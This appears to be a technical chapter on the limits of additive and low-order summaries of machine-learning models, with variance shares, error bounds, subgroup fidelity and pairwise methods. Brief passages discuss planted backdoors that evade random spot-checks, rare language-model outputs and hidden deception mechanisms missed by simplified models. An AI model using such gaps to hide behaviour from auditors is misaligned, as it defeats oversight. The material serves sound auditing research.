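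Evidence from language models is still limited. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, note that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets and that the word interactions it finds are hard to interpret. Bin Yu also co-wrote both SPEX papers, so this is not an independent review, but she has no obvious reason to understate the evidence. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the language models tested have at most eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

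### Training examples and attention heads

The same approach works for anything that researchers can include or leave out. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to CIFAR-10 training images. Each input indicated whether a particular image was in the training set, and the output was a trained network's score for the correct class of one test image minus its highest score for a wrong class.

Pairs of training images interacted in two ways. Including two near-duplicates helped less than the sum of their separate effects. Other pairs, sometimes from different classes, helped more than that sum, perhaps because they jointly determined the network's boundary between classes. An additive summary would overstate the value of a pair of near-duplicates and understate the value of a complementary pair.

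Saunshi and colleagues' earlier estimates directly address how much of the variance comes from interactions, which these examples do not show. They give the share of the variance that even the best linear model of the training set cannot capture. Their two sets of estimates roughly agree, which suggests that an additive summary really does work better for some test images than for others. As with prompts, each share applies to a single case, and its reference distribution is a random choice of training images.

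The last inputs are attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different positions in the text. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They did this separately for layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. In the fitted trees, interactions accounted for a markedly larger share of the variance in the deeper layers, mostly because of interactions between heads in the same layer.

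They then used each summary to choose which heads to remove. With the same number of heads left, the model answered more test questions correctly when they chose using ProxySPEX than when they used a linear fit, which captures only each head's separate effect. The variance shares describe the fitted trees, and they apply to the language model only to the extent that the trees reproduce its accuracy.

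## What a high share does not guarantee for individual predictions

A main-effect share describes an average over many inputs, but a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the summary is accurate for their own score. High average fidelity limits how many scores the summary can get badly wrong, without usefully limiting the error for any single score.

### From an average to single inputs

Let e be the share of the variance that a summary leaves unexplained, so that e = 1 − R². For the best additive summary of a model with independent inputs, e is one minus the main-effect share. Let σ be the standard deviation of the model's output. The mean squared error is then eσ². If a fraction p of inputs have an error of at least tσ, those inputs alone add at least pt²σ² to the mean squared error, so pt² cannot exceed e:

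fraction of inputs with an error of tσ or more ≤ e/t²

| Share explained | Wrong by 0.5σ or more | Wrong by σ or more | Wrong by 2σ or more | Wrong by 3σ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | at most 80% | at most 20% | at most 5% | at most 2.2% |
| 95% | at most 20% | at most 5% | at most 1.25% | at most 0.56% |
| 99% | at most 4% | at most 1% | at most 0.25% | at most 0.11% |

This is a form of Chebyshev's inequality, and it holds for any summary and any reference distribution, including one with correlated inputs. Large errors are usually much rarer than these limits allow. If the errors were normally distributed, a summary that explains 95% of the variance would be wrong by σ or more for about 8 inputs in a million, while the inequality allows up to 5 in 100.

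But the limit cannot be lower without more information about the errors. Suppose a model is additive except in a region containing 1% of cases, where it also adds σ × x1x2. Here x1 and x2 are independent, and each equals +1 or −1 with equal chance. The extra term averages to zero over either input, so it is pure interaction and the best additive summary misses all of it. The summary is exactly right in 99% of cases and wrong by σ in the other 1%, which is the maximum in the table for a share of 99%.

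The income-and-debt summary of the lender's network has a fidelity of 0.96, yet it differs from the network's output by 5 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, for every applicant. Another summary with the same fidelity could match the network exactly for 99% of applicants and be off by 50 points for the rest.

For a single input that occurs with probability p, the inequality allows an error of up to σ√(e/p). If the share is 99% and the input occurs once in a million cases, this bound is 100 standard deviations.

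### Yes-or-no decisions

Many models end in a decision, such as approving every application that scores above a threshold. Suppose the analyst applies the same threshold to the summary. If the network's score is above the threshold and the summary's is below it, the two scores must differ by at least the network's distance from the threshold. The summary can therefore reach a different decision only where its error is at least as large as that distance. For any margin m, this requires either a score within mσ of the threshold or an error of at least mσ, so

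fraction of decisions that differ ≤ fraction of scores within mσ of the threshold + e/m²

The analyst can choose the m that gives the lowest total. If no score lies within one standard deviation of the threshold, a share of 99% limits the disagreements to 1%.

The guarantee is much weaker when many scores are close to the threshold. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the threshold is their mean. A summary with 99% fidelity could then disagree with the model on about 27% of decisions if all its errors fell on the scores closest to the threshold, where an error of a third of a standard deviation or less is enough to change the decision. If the errors were normal and unrelated to the summary's predictions, it would disagree on about 3%.

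How often the summary's decisions differ from those of the lender's network depends on the approval threshold. Applicants with a low income and low debt, who make up a quarter of all applicants, score 40 under the network and 45 under the summary. If the lender approves scores of 42 or more, the network rejects these applicants and the summary approves them, so a summary with a fidelity of 0.96 gets a quarter of the decisions wrong. With a threshold of 70, all of its decisions match the network's.

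Errors may also be larger near the threshold than elsewhere. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) evaluates local surrogates for 50 cases near a neural network's decision boundary. The score compares each surrogate with a constant prediction, and a perfect match to the network scores 1. Surrogates trained on the network's yes-or-no decisions averaged 0.26 in the region closest to each case and 0.79 in the outer region. Although the test used local surrogates rather than global summaries, an analyst who cares about decisions should measure agreement on decisions directly.

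### A jump that almost never happens

Suppose an additive model's output has a standard deviation of 1. The model then gains ten more inputs, each on or off with equal chance and independent of everything else, and its output rises by 5 whenever all ten are on. This happens in one case in 1,024. The variance of the jump is 25 × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024), or about 0.024, so the total variance is about 1.024 and the main-effect share is about 97.6%.

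| | Ten inputs | Twenty inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the jump | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Main-effect share | 97.6% | 99.998% |
| Error of the best additive summary when the jump occurs | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| Random queries for a 95% chance of seeing a jump | about 3,100 | about 3.1 million |

Making the jump rarer brings the share closer to 100% without reducing the error when the jump occurs. The inequality is nearly exact here. With ten inputs, it implies that an error of 4.95 can occur in at most one case in 1,013, and it actually occurs in one in 1,024.

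The partial dependence curves give no useful warning, because turning on one of the ten inputs raises the average output by only about 0.01. Each input's total Sobol' index is about 1.2%, which a careful analyst might notice, but with twenty inputs it falls to 0.0012%. The pairwise H² is 1/3 for any two of these inputs in both cases, because its denominator is the pair's joint effect, which is tiny. But estimating H² requires queries in which all the other inputs in the group are on, and with twenty inputs only one random case in 262,144 meets this condition. If no query triggers the jump, the model looks perfectly additive.

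A SHAP explanation of a single triggered prediction would show the jump clearly, with each of the ten inputs getting about 0.5, but such a prediction is hard to find.

Someone could also deliberately build a rare response into a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier, and point out that random spot-checks will miss wrong behaviour on rare inputs.

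Rare behaviour is a problem in language models even when nobody has planted it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling. One searches for inputs that produce the output, and the other extrapolates from the scores the model gives to possible outputs. Both did better than random sampling on small models, and the search did best. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the search often finds no such input and returns an estimate of zero. Their proposed method uses the model's internal activations, which an analyst with only black-box access cannot see.

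### A close match that misses the network's advantage

The variance that a low-order summary misses can matter for ordinary inputs too. People usually accept a network's complexity because the network predicts better than a simple model, and that advantage may come entirely from the part the summary leaves out.

In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, the network's R² against the actual costs was 9 percentage points higher than that of a linear model trained directly on them. The linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but none of this advantage, because no linear function can predict the costs better than the best linear model for the same cases. The network's entire advantage lay in the 8% of its output variance that the surrogate missed.

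The surrogate's R² was 11 points below that of the directly trained linear model, but this further drop may partly be an artifact of the experiment. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the cases used for scoring, the mean squared difference between their predictions would equal 11% of the variance of the costs and account for most of the network's 13% error. A linear correction could then raise the network's R² to 0.98. Medical costs probably depend too much on chance for that, so differences between samples or a poorly fitted surrogate may explain some of the drop. The 9-point loss does not depend on what caused this further drop.

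Additive summaries have the same limitation, since none can predict outcomes better than the best additive model. Real patterns in demand made up most of what Tan and colleagues' additive summary of the bike-rental network left out.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

A summary may also be faithful on familiar inputs and fail on new ones that the model itself handles well. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers, the kind of neural network used for language models. (This is Dan Friedman, not the Friedman of the H-statistic.)

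Friedman and colleagues simplified the inside of a transformer network instead of fitting a function to its outputs. A transformer's attention heads compare vectors, called queries and keys, to decide which earlier parts of the text to use. The researchers found the directions in which these vectors varied most across 1,000 training sequences, removed the other directions, and ran the network again.

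Their first networks were trained on 200,000 sequences to predict closing brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten levels deep. The simplified network, which kept only 4 of the 32 dimensions, made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified network often made a different prediction. On nesting deeper than ten levels, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

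The second set of networks predicted the next character in Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and found that the simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest effect came from a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. After they reduced it to 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

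The bracket networks suggest why this happens. Their simplified versions kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which were enough for familiar sequences. They lost finer distinctions between depths, which accounted for little of the variance in training but which the network needed for new sequences. Similarly, a main-effect share can fail to reveal an interaction that has little variance on the reference distribution but matters more elsewhere.

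Simplification does not always have this effect. Friedman and colleagues found no clear drop in agreement on Java code with deeper nesting, or on a command-following test that used a familiar verb in new combinations. Another simplification, which limits the head to its highest-scoring position, made the bracket network slightly more accurate than the original on deep nesting. The networks were small and none of the simplifications was an additive summary, so the results do not show how far an additive summary's fidelity would fall.

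Later work raises the same concern about other simplified models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, discusses the sparse models that researchers train to reproduce a language model's activations. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in the sparse model, the original may still have one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open language models can explain closed ones, notes that researchers rarely measure directly whether findings about one model carry over to another.

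### When the average is what matters

A low main-effect share still shows that no additive summary can fit the model well on the chosen distribution and output scale, because the limit applies to curves of any shape. It also guarantees a large error for at least one input, because the mean squared error can't be eσ² or more unless some input has an error of at least √e × σ. With a share of 50%, every additive summary is wrong by at least 0.71 standard deviations for some input.

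A linear surrogate can have low fidelity even when the main-effect share is high, because curvature alone can lower its fidelity. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for a network trained on x × sin(x) had a fidelity of −0.01, although the network had only one input and therefore a main-effect share of 100%.

A high share is enough when only the average error matters. If a lender wants to forecast the average score of the next 100 applicants, the income-and-debt summary would typically be wrong by only about half a point, because it is too high as often as it is too low. An analyst can also rely on the variance shares to identify which inputs cause most of the variation in a model's output, since that is what they measure.

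### What to report beside the share

An auditor who has to answer for individual decisions needs to report the largest errors as well as the share. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose finding the largest difference between a model and a trusted reference model over every input that could occur, however unlikely. In the example of the rare jump, the largest difference between the model and its best additive summary is about 5, whether the model has ten or twenty input variables. Wei and colleagues can compute the maximum exactly when both models are decision trees or additive models, and can bound it for ensembles of trees. For a neural network, an analyst usually has to search, and the largest error found is only a lower limit on the true maximum. They also warn that a large difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove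 danger, because the models may differ for good reasons.

Random test cases are especially misleading when someone uses the summary to choose among inputs. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study searches that use a fast surrogate to pick the most promising of many candidates, such as designs for neural networks. They prove that the candidate predicted to be best can be the worst one, even when the surrogate's R² is arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose a surrogate greatly overrates one candidate in 1,000 and always ranks such candidates first. A random check would nearly always find an accurate prediction, but the top-ranked of 1,000 random candidates would be an overrated one 63% of the time.

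Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing the surrogate's choices by repeatedly drawing a set of candidates, letting the surrogate pick one, and evaluating the pick properly. In their experiments, the results of 120 such rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the surrogate's performance in actual searches. R² had a correlation as low as 0.33 with the value lost by following the surrogate.

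The auditor should also report errors by subgroup. If a group makes up a fraction q of the population, the summary's mean squared error within that group can be as high as eσ²/q, where e is the unexplained share of the variance and σ² is the variance of the model's output over the whole population. With a share of 95% and a group that makes up 5% of the population, that maximum equals σ².

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences for additive summaries of neural networks. They compared how often the summary's yes-or-no predictions matched the network's in each group with how often they matched overall.

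| Prediction | Groups | How far the worst group fell below the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2, by sex | 0.8 points |
| Passing the bar exam | 5, by race | 13.5 points |
| Death in intensive care | 2, by sex | 1.2 points |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.2 points |

The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the minority. The gap was small on three of the four datasets, but average fidelity alone would not have shown which dataset was the exception.

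Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that a summary misstates the difference in average output between two groups by the difference between its average errors for those groups. The best additive summary has an average error of zero at every value of each input, so if sex is an input, it reproduces the average output for men and for women exactly. It may not do so for groups defined by an attribute that is not an input, or by two inputs together, such as young applicants with high debt.

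Finally, the auditor should test the summary on shifted inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues say that faithfulness may need to be reassessed in each new setting. If the shift makes no combination of inputs more than k times as common, the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of k, and so does the limit e/t², with σ still measured on the original population. When k is 5, a summary with a share of 99% would be wrong by σ or more for at most 5% of inputs.

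For a rare combination of inputs, k can be very large. Suppose each of the ten inputs that trigger the jump is on 90% of the time instead of 50%. All ten are then on in 35% of cases, about 357 times as often as before. The fidelity of the original summary falls from 0.976 to about −0.28, although the model has not changed. If the jump required twenty inputs, the same shift would raise its frequency from one in a million cases to 12%.

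When real outcomes are available, the auditor should score both the model and the summary against them after the shift. In Eshbaugh's California test, the surrogate's typical error against actual prices was 0.20 higher than the network's for middle incomes and 0.09 lower for the highest tenth, although its fidelity was about the same in both groups.

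## Summaries that go beyond one curve per input

When a model's main-effect share is low, redrawing the curves cannot improve the summary much. Selbæk and Hammer point out that explaining a complex model additively loses the same information as fitting an additive model. To get a more faithful summary, an analyst has to add terms for groups of inputs, describe the model separately in different regions, or redefine the inputs. These changes can raise fidelity, but they usually give the reader more to take in.

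### Adding pairs

A pairwise additive model is the sum of a constant, one curve per input, and a function of two inputs for some or all of the pairs. The reader sees each pair term as a heat map. When the inputs are independent, each added pair raises the highest possible fidelity by that pair's share of the variance, up to the limit for order two.

The superconductivity data have 81 inputs, which give 3,240 pairs and 85,320 triples. Even the pairs are too many to study as heat maps, so programs that fit these models usually keep only the highest-ranked ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) describes how the explainable boosting machine (EBM) does this. The EBM first fits one curve per input with small decision trees. It then ranks the pairs by using each one to fit a crude model to the remaining errors. The crude model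 divides the plane into four quadrants and gives each quadrant a constant. Only the pairs that reduce the error most get a full term.

The quadrant test can miss interactions. Hu and colleagues simulated an outcome that included the product of sin(πx5) and sin(πx6), which changes sign many times across the plane. When the inputs were correlated, EBM and GAMI-Net, a neural network that uses the same test, both left this pair out of their ten most important interactions. GAMI-Lin-T, a tree-based method with a more flexible test, detected it.

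Another of their simulations shows the limit of second-order models. The outcome included two three-way interactions whose combined variance, calculated from the formula, was about 0.3. The noise had a variance of 0.25, so if the inputs were independent, no model limited to curves and pairs could have a mean squared error much below 0.55. With independent inputs and 500,000 cases, the three pairwise models had errors of 0.55 to 0.57, while boosted trees without this restriction had an error of 0.34. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.5, GAMI-Net and GAMI-Lin-T also had errors of 0.34, because curves and pairs could then approximate part of the three-way interactions.

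On real data from a million mortgages with more than 50 inputs, models with no interactions beyond pairs predicted troubled loans almost as well as boosted trees, with AUCs between 85.0 and 85.6 compared with 86.1. But the pairwise models ranked different interactions highest. Several of EBM's top ten involved an indicator of late delinquency, which applies to only 0.2% of cases, while GAMI-Lin-T had none of these in its top ten. Which interactions rank highest can therefore depend on the fitting program, even when the predictions are about equally good.

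Hu and colleagues trained their models on actual outcomes. In *Meta-ANOVA*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) instead fit components of up to four inputs each to the outputs of a black box. To avoid testing every group of inputs, they measure how much the joint effect of a small group varies with the other inputs. If it does not vary at all, no larger group containing the small one can have an interaction, so they can discard all the larger groups.

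In the three-input example, f = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2 + 2x1x2x3, the joint effect of x1 and x3 varies in proportion to x2, so the triple remains a candidate for a three-way interaction even though the H-statistic for x1 and x3 is zero.

On five real datasets, replacing the black box with these components reduced accuracy only slightly. The mean squared error for California house prices rose from 0.164 to 0.165, and the largest loss was in AUC on German credit data, which fell from 78.7 to 77.8. These figures measure predictive accuracy, not fidelity to the black box.

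### Purification

A pair term can contain main effects, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose two versions of a pairwise additive model both reproduce the four scores of the lender's network exactly. The first starts at 40, adds 50 for a high income, subtracts 20 for high debt, and subtracts another 20 if both are high. The second starts at 50, subtracts 30 for a low income, adds 40 for low debt, and subtracts 20 if both are low. A reader of the first would conclude that the interaction lowers the scores of applicants with a high income and high debt, and a reader of the second that it does so for applicants with a low income and low debt.

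Lengerich and colleagues solve this problem with purification, which takes any part of the pair term that depends on only one input and moves it into that input's curve. The table shows the steps for the version that starts at 40, assuming all four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Income | Debt | Pair term as fitted | After subtracting the average for each income | After subtracting the average for each debt level |
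|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| low | high | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| high | low | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| high | high | −20 | −10 | −5 |

The fitted pair term averages 0 for low incomes and −10 for high incomes. The −10 moves to the income curve, which now adds 40 for a high income instead of 50. The rest of the pair term averages 5 for low debt and −5 for high debt, and these averages move to the debt curve. Centring both curves gives a constant of 50, an income effect of plus or minus 20 and a debt effect of plus or minus 15, which are the ANOVA components. The version that starts at 50 gives the same result.

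Purification also matters when an analyst drops the pair term and keeps only the curves. Without its pair term, the version that starts at 40 scores applicants with high income and high debt at 70 instead of 50. Its fidelity is 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the purified curves.

For larger groups, the algorithm starts with the highest order and works down, moving parts of triples into pairs and parts of pairs into curves. If the inputs are correlated, subtracting the averages for one input can change those for the other, so the algorithm repeats until all the averages are zero. In tests by Lengerich and colleagues, nearly everything moved in the first round.

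They also purified a boosted-tree model of California house prices. Before purification, the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. This was an artefact of main effects of location hidden in the pair term, and purification removed it without changing the predictions. However, purified curves can be more jagged than the originals because they take on noise that was previously hidden in the pair terms.

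### Networks that search for larger groups

For many neural networks built from separate components, researchers must choose the components before training. With 50 inputs, including every triple would add 19,600 small networks, so researchers usually stop at pairs. Two recent designs instead select the groups of inputs during training.

*Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bayesian-TPNN, a sum of simple units that each depend on their own group of inputs. During training, the algorithm proposes random changes, such as adding a unit or replacing an input in a group, and tends to accept those that fit the data better. It often creates a new unit by copying an existing unit's group and adding one more input. A strong interaction with no lower-order effects is probably harder to find this way.

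On Madelon, an artificial classification dataset with 500 inputs, most of them irrelevant, Bayesian-TPNN had an AUC of 85.4, compared with 58.7 for an earlier network limited to main effects and pairs. The most important component that Bayesian-TPNN found involves four inputs. Bayesian-TPNN also had a much lower error than the earlier network on a small dataset about servo motors. On the other six datasets, the differences were small or within the variation between data splits, so groups of more than two inputs seem to matter a great deal in some problems but hardly at all in many others.

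*SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) replaces the random search with ordinary gradient training. Each unit multiplies one curve per input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped function. Training pushes the weights towards zero for most inputs. After training, SCAN deletes the weights below a small threshold, and the inputs that remain form the unit's group. The units' raw terms can still contain lower-order effects, so a final step separates these out by averaging and subtracting, much as purification does. SCAN scored 89.5 on Madelon, compared with 81.8 for EBM and 89.4 for boosted trees.

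They also used SCAN to predict how breast cancers respond to chemotherapy from the activity of 12,502 genes, which form about 78 million pairs. The final model has 53 main effects, seven pairs and one triple, which is few enough to plot, but the evidence that these are the right components is weak. They trained it on only 306 patients, and its AUC on 182 new patients was 72.6, hardly better than EBM's 71.4. Training on another sample of patients might well lead to a different set of genes.

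### Separate curves for separate regions

Another option is to split the data into regions and draw one curve per input in each region. For the bike-rental model, an analyst could draw one curve for time of day on working days and another for the remaining days. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) propose GADGET, an algorithm that looks for such regions automatically.

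GADGET can work with several kinds of curve. For partial dependence, it computes a separate curve for each case, shifts each curve so that its average is zero, and then averages the curves. The shifted curves coincide unless the input interacts with others. The squared distances between the individual curves and the average curve measure how much their shapes differ.

The algorithm tries every available way to split the data in two at a value of one input. It chooses the split that minimizes the sum of these squared distances over all the inputs of interest, then repeats the search inside each part. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the interactions disappear after enough splits, provided the algorithm may split on every input involved in them.

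A single split on x2 is enough for the product f = x1x2, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The curves for x1 rise when x2 is +1, where f = x1, and fall when x2 is −1, where f = −x1. The main-effect share is therefore 100% within each half of the data, although it is 0% overall.

Herbinger and colleagues tested a similar case with a small neural network trained on 500 simulated cases. The outcome rose with x1 when x3 was positive and fell otherwise. The partial dependence curve for x1 was nearly flat, but GADGET split the data at x3 ≈ 0, which removed almost all of the interaction.

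Smooth interactions need more regions. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, cutting the range of x2 into k equal intervals allows a fidelity of at most 1 − 1/k² for the product x1x2, which is 75% with two regions, 94% with four and 98% with eight. Each region has its own set of curves, so a model with ten inputs and eight regions would need up to 80 curves. Herbinger and colleagues say that analysts rarely want to run the algorithm to the end, because a large number of regions is hard to interpret.

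Choosing the regions separately for each input can reduce the number of curves needed. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes CALM, a model that does this. With eight inputs and two levels of splits for each, CALM has at most four curves per input, or 32 in total. Each case uses one curve per input, so the curves can combine into as many as 65,536 different additive models. This makes the whole model much harder to understand than a single case, whose eight curves are easy to look up.

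Regional curves are still subject to the limit for summaries of a given order. A curve for x1 that changes with the sign of x2 is a function of two inputs, so the two-region summary of x1x2 has order two. *GRANITE* (2026) defines a regional explanation as an ordinary explanation whose reference distribution covers only one region. A share of 100% within a region therefore applies only to the cases in that region.

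### Changing the inputs

Whether a function is additive depends on the inputs used to describe it. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal inputs. Their product has no main effects, but it can also be written as

x1x2 = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4

When the inputs are standard normal, the sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2 are also independent. If the analyst treats the sum and difference as the inputs, the function is the sum of two curves and its main-effect share rises from 0% to 100%, even though the model and the population haven't changed.

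The same change can also destroy additive structure. The function x1² − x2² is additive in the original inputs, but it equals (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2), so it has no main effects when the inputs are the sum and the difference.

An additive index model is a sum of curves, each a function of a weighted sum of the original inputs. The fitting program chooses both the weights and the curves, so it searches for helpful combinations of inputs automatically. Hu and colleagues trace these models to projection pursuit, a 1981 method by Friedman and Stuetzle. To interpret the curves, the reader has to understand the weighted sums. A loan applicant would recognize income minus annual debt payments, but would learn little from a curve plotted against 0.4 times income minus 1.3 times age.

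### Low order and simplicity

Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. This function is exclusive OR. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the function's main-effect share is zero, yet "the light is on when the switches are in different positions" describes it completely.

Adding switches raises the order of the interaction, but the rule still fits in one sentence. If twenty switches control the light and it is on when an odd number of them are up, the output is a pure interaction of order twenty.

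An additive model, on the other hand, can be unreadable. An additive summary of the digit classifier would need 784 curves, one for each pixel. Even if its fidelity were 100%, few people could learn from those curves which features the network uses to recognize a handwritten seven.

Hiabu and colleagues write that a global interpretation is arguably feasible only for functions composed of low-dimensional structures, since people cannot visualise functions of many inputs. This is a good argument about plots, but the rule for the twenty switches depends on every switch and is easy to understand without a plot.

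Splitting a function into components can make it look more complicated. Hu and colleagues give the example |x1| × x2. With independent standard normal inputs, its components are roughly 0.8x2 and (|x1| − 0.8)x2. The main effect, 0.8x2, accounts for about 64% of the variance, but neither component resembles the short original formula.

Two summaries of the same order can also differ in how hard they are to use. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) merges interaction terms that share inputs into larger groups, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Suppose a summary has ten two-valued inputs. If its interactions form five separate pairs, a reader can study each pair alone and has 20 combinations to consider, but if the pairs overlap so that they link all ten inputs, the merged group has 1,024 combinations.

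The variance shares therefore limit only summaries of a given order in given inputs, not every short description. A model with a low main-effect share may still have a simple explanation, though the share does not help anyone find it. An analyst can test any proposed rule by treating it as a summary g and comparing it with the model on new inputs. For the twenty switches, a rule that counted the wrong set of switches would be right half the time, so it would pass twenty random checks about once in a million attempts.
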